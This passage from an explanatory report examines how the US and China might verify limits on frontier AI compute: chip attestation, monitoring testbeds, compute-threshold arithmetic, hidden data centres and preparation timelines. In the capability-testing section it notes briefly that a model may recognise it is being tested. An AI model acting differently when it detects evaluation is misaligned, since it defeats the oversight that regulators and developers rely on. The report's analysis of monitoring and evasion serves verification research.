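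Cankaya and colleagues have designed this device on paper. They expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months from fairly cheap parts. The working draft also sets ambitious targets for a complete monitoring system, which should fit existing data centres, take weeks or months to install and cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent.

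*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two verification trials but gives no results from either. Amodo is building a pilot on a rack of H200 chips that would record network traffic and rerun declared work to see whether the results match. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed of H100 servers inside a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have a commercial interest in demand for verification.

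#### Letting the chip vouch for itself

Some chips can already isolate a program from the computer's owner and sign a statement of which program ran (attestation). The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers this usable today on recent Nvidia chips, for less sensitive work on a limited scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as needing more research before a treaty could rely on it, partly because existing versions protect work on one GPU, while frontier training uses thousands.

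Attestation is harder to use between political rivals because China would have to trust a signature from an Nvidia chip, and the United States would have to trust one from a Huawei chip. Each might suspect the other of secretly altering the hardware. Cankaya and colleagues try to avoid this problem by letting each side use its own equipment to check its rival's.

### Testing what a model can do

Even a perfect record of a model's training would not show how dangerous the model was. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that developers increasingly add capability after training, for example by letting a model reason for longer, attempt a problem many times or use other software. In one illustration, a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the developer used more compute each time the model ran.

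Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on running models. Fifteen use technology that major AI providers already use commercially. However, none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself. A government might therefore use these methods to supervise companies on its territory, but other governments could not rely on them to check that government's own projects. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 methods, giving five the same rating and differing by one step on the other two.

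Testing a model directly has the same two weaknesses as testing a treaty-following agent. The model may recognise the test, and D may secretly use a different model from the one tested. Amodo lists the identity of the model in use among the claims that verification should cover.

### How many chips it takes to break a limit

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. A thousand chips would perform 4 × 10¹⁷ per second and reach 10²⁴ in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Sixteen chips would need about five years. (The two-year estimate in the previous section assumed that the chips ran close to their top speed, which real training rarely achieves.)

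More efficient training would weaken this protection. The table uses the estimate cited by Scher and colleagues that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

| Years after the limit begins | Compute for the same capability | Time with 1,000 chips | Time with 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 10 days | 20 months |
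| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 days | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP | 1 day | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 9 hours | 3 weeks |

A little over four years after the limit began, developers could produce the same capability with less than 10²² FLOP, and the draft requires no approval for runs that small. Governments could keep lowering the limits only for a short time. After three years of progress, they would have to cut the 16-chip limit to less than one chip to make a small cluster take five years again.

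If it worked, the draft's ban on research into more efficient training would slow changes to the numbers in the table, but it would be harder to verify than the limit on chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to verify such a ban and acknowledges that this work could also help people evade the rules or serve harmful ends.

### The enforcement breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the compute threshold at which a measure stops working. They divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping anyone from using monitored chips to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden.

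They expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as the threshold falls. If inspectors could not tell what a monitored site was doing, they could shut off its power. If governments lost track of new chips, they could halt production at the few factories that make them. Neither step would help them find chips in a building they did not know about.

A higher limit is easier to verify, but it also lets developers build much more powerful models. At the speed assumed above, a developer would need about 290 chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, about 2,900 to reach 10²⁵, and about 290,000 to reach 10²⁷. Satellites reliably detect only sites with more than about 10,000 chips, so they could probably reveal a site capable of breaking the highest of these limits, but not one just large enough to break either of the other two.

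Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements or for ways to verify them. Four would limit training compute, to 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in two, including Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The proposals generally focus on controlling chips that governments already know about, and two, including Aguirre's, contain no measure for finding hidden chips. Only the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict outsiders' access to rented computing, although the United States now treats such rentals as a serious gap in its export controls.

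These findings don't necessarily mean that researchers should concentrate on detection, because progress there may be harder than on the other tasks. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that a state might be able to hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public studies suggest.

The analysis covers specialised AI chips but not ordinary consumer ones. It also leaves out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and what they would do after finding a violation. Governments failed to settle that last question in the cases of Iran and North Korea.

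### How long preparation would take

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) examined which agreements states could verify under unfavourable conditions. It assumed that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better methods could quickly reduce the compute needed for a given capability. It also assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work.

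The first of the three main findings was that states could verify many agreements without speculative technology. They could already check that partners were using pooled resources for a shared project. They could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. One approach would require major investment in special monitoring hardware and in a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where computers could examine private records without revealing them.

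The second finding was that detailed rules for weapons and other mobile devices that use AI would remain very difficult to verify, even after five years of effort. This is a problem for the oral understanding between Trump and Xi on military decisions. The third was that research and policy work done now could make later agreements cheaper and less risky for a state's security.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, also by Ansari, is less encouraging about the technology. It rates 20 hardware mechanisms as deployable now, possible soon, in need of research, or speculative. At least eight have a version that is deployable now, including power monitoring, export controls and access rules for cloud computing. But most of these were not designed to prove anything to a rival government. Of the six methods for verifying claims, only physical inspection is deployable now.

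Several of the methods that would help a treaty most are still at the research stage. They include meters inside chips that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and switches that disable chips used without permission. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. That makes five and a half to eight years in total. Harack and colleagues' plan could be faster because it does not require new chips to replace old ones first.

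Even a few years of preparation may be too long if governments begin only after a pause starts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country that pauses frontier development and a follower that could secretly advance. If the world's compute keeps growing during the pause, a country that cheats could reach the paused frontier sooner, leaving the other less time to respond. Both would therefore need closer and more expensive monitoring, until the monitoring cost one country more than it gained from cooperating.

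In Gan's example, cooperation can last until month 18.9. Safety research that both countries match and verify extends this to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on uncertain inputs, but all three periods are shorter than the five years of preparation that Harack and colleagues considered. If those figures are roughly right, governments would have to build most of the monitoring system before they agreed to a pause.

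### Where the United States and China could start

On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers on how the two countries might check each other's promises. The paper recommends turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, such as "this data centre has 5,000 chips and only runs finished models", rather than vague ones like "We develop AI responsibly".

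Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. The approaches differ in maturity, and they do not treat any as ready for immediate use everywhere. Officials and companies in both the United States and China would have to help test them. They also want research on verification that both sides can trust, since China is unlikely to accept a monitoring device designed only by Americans, and the United States is unlikely to accept one designed only by China.

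The tests and ratings above suggest that the easiest claims to check would be those about where declared data centres are, how many chips they contain and, later, whether those chips are training a model. The hardest would be a promise that no undeclared data centre exists. Checking even the easier claims would require each government to let its rival's inspectors or equipment into some of its most valuable facilities.

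Official talks have not gone that far. In mid-November, even the channel for reporting incidents was not yet working, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress has since recommended using the US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures.

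Two countries could start testing ways to verify limits on AI before either accepted one. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare ways of verifying a treaty. Amodo cites this Joint Verification Experiment as a model for AI. In a modern version, both countries could install monitoring equipment on a few racks of chips and let experts from both sides try to defeat it, without exposing any developer's frontier models.
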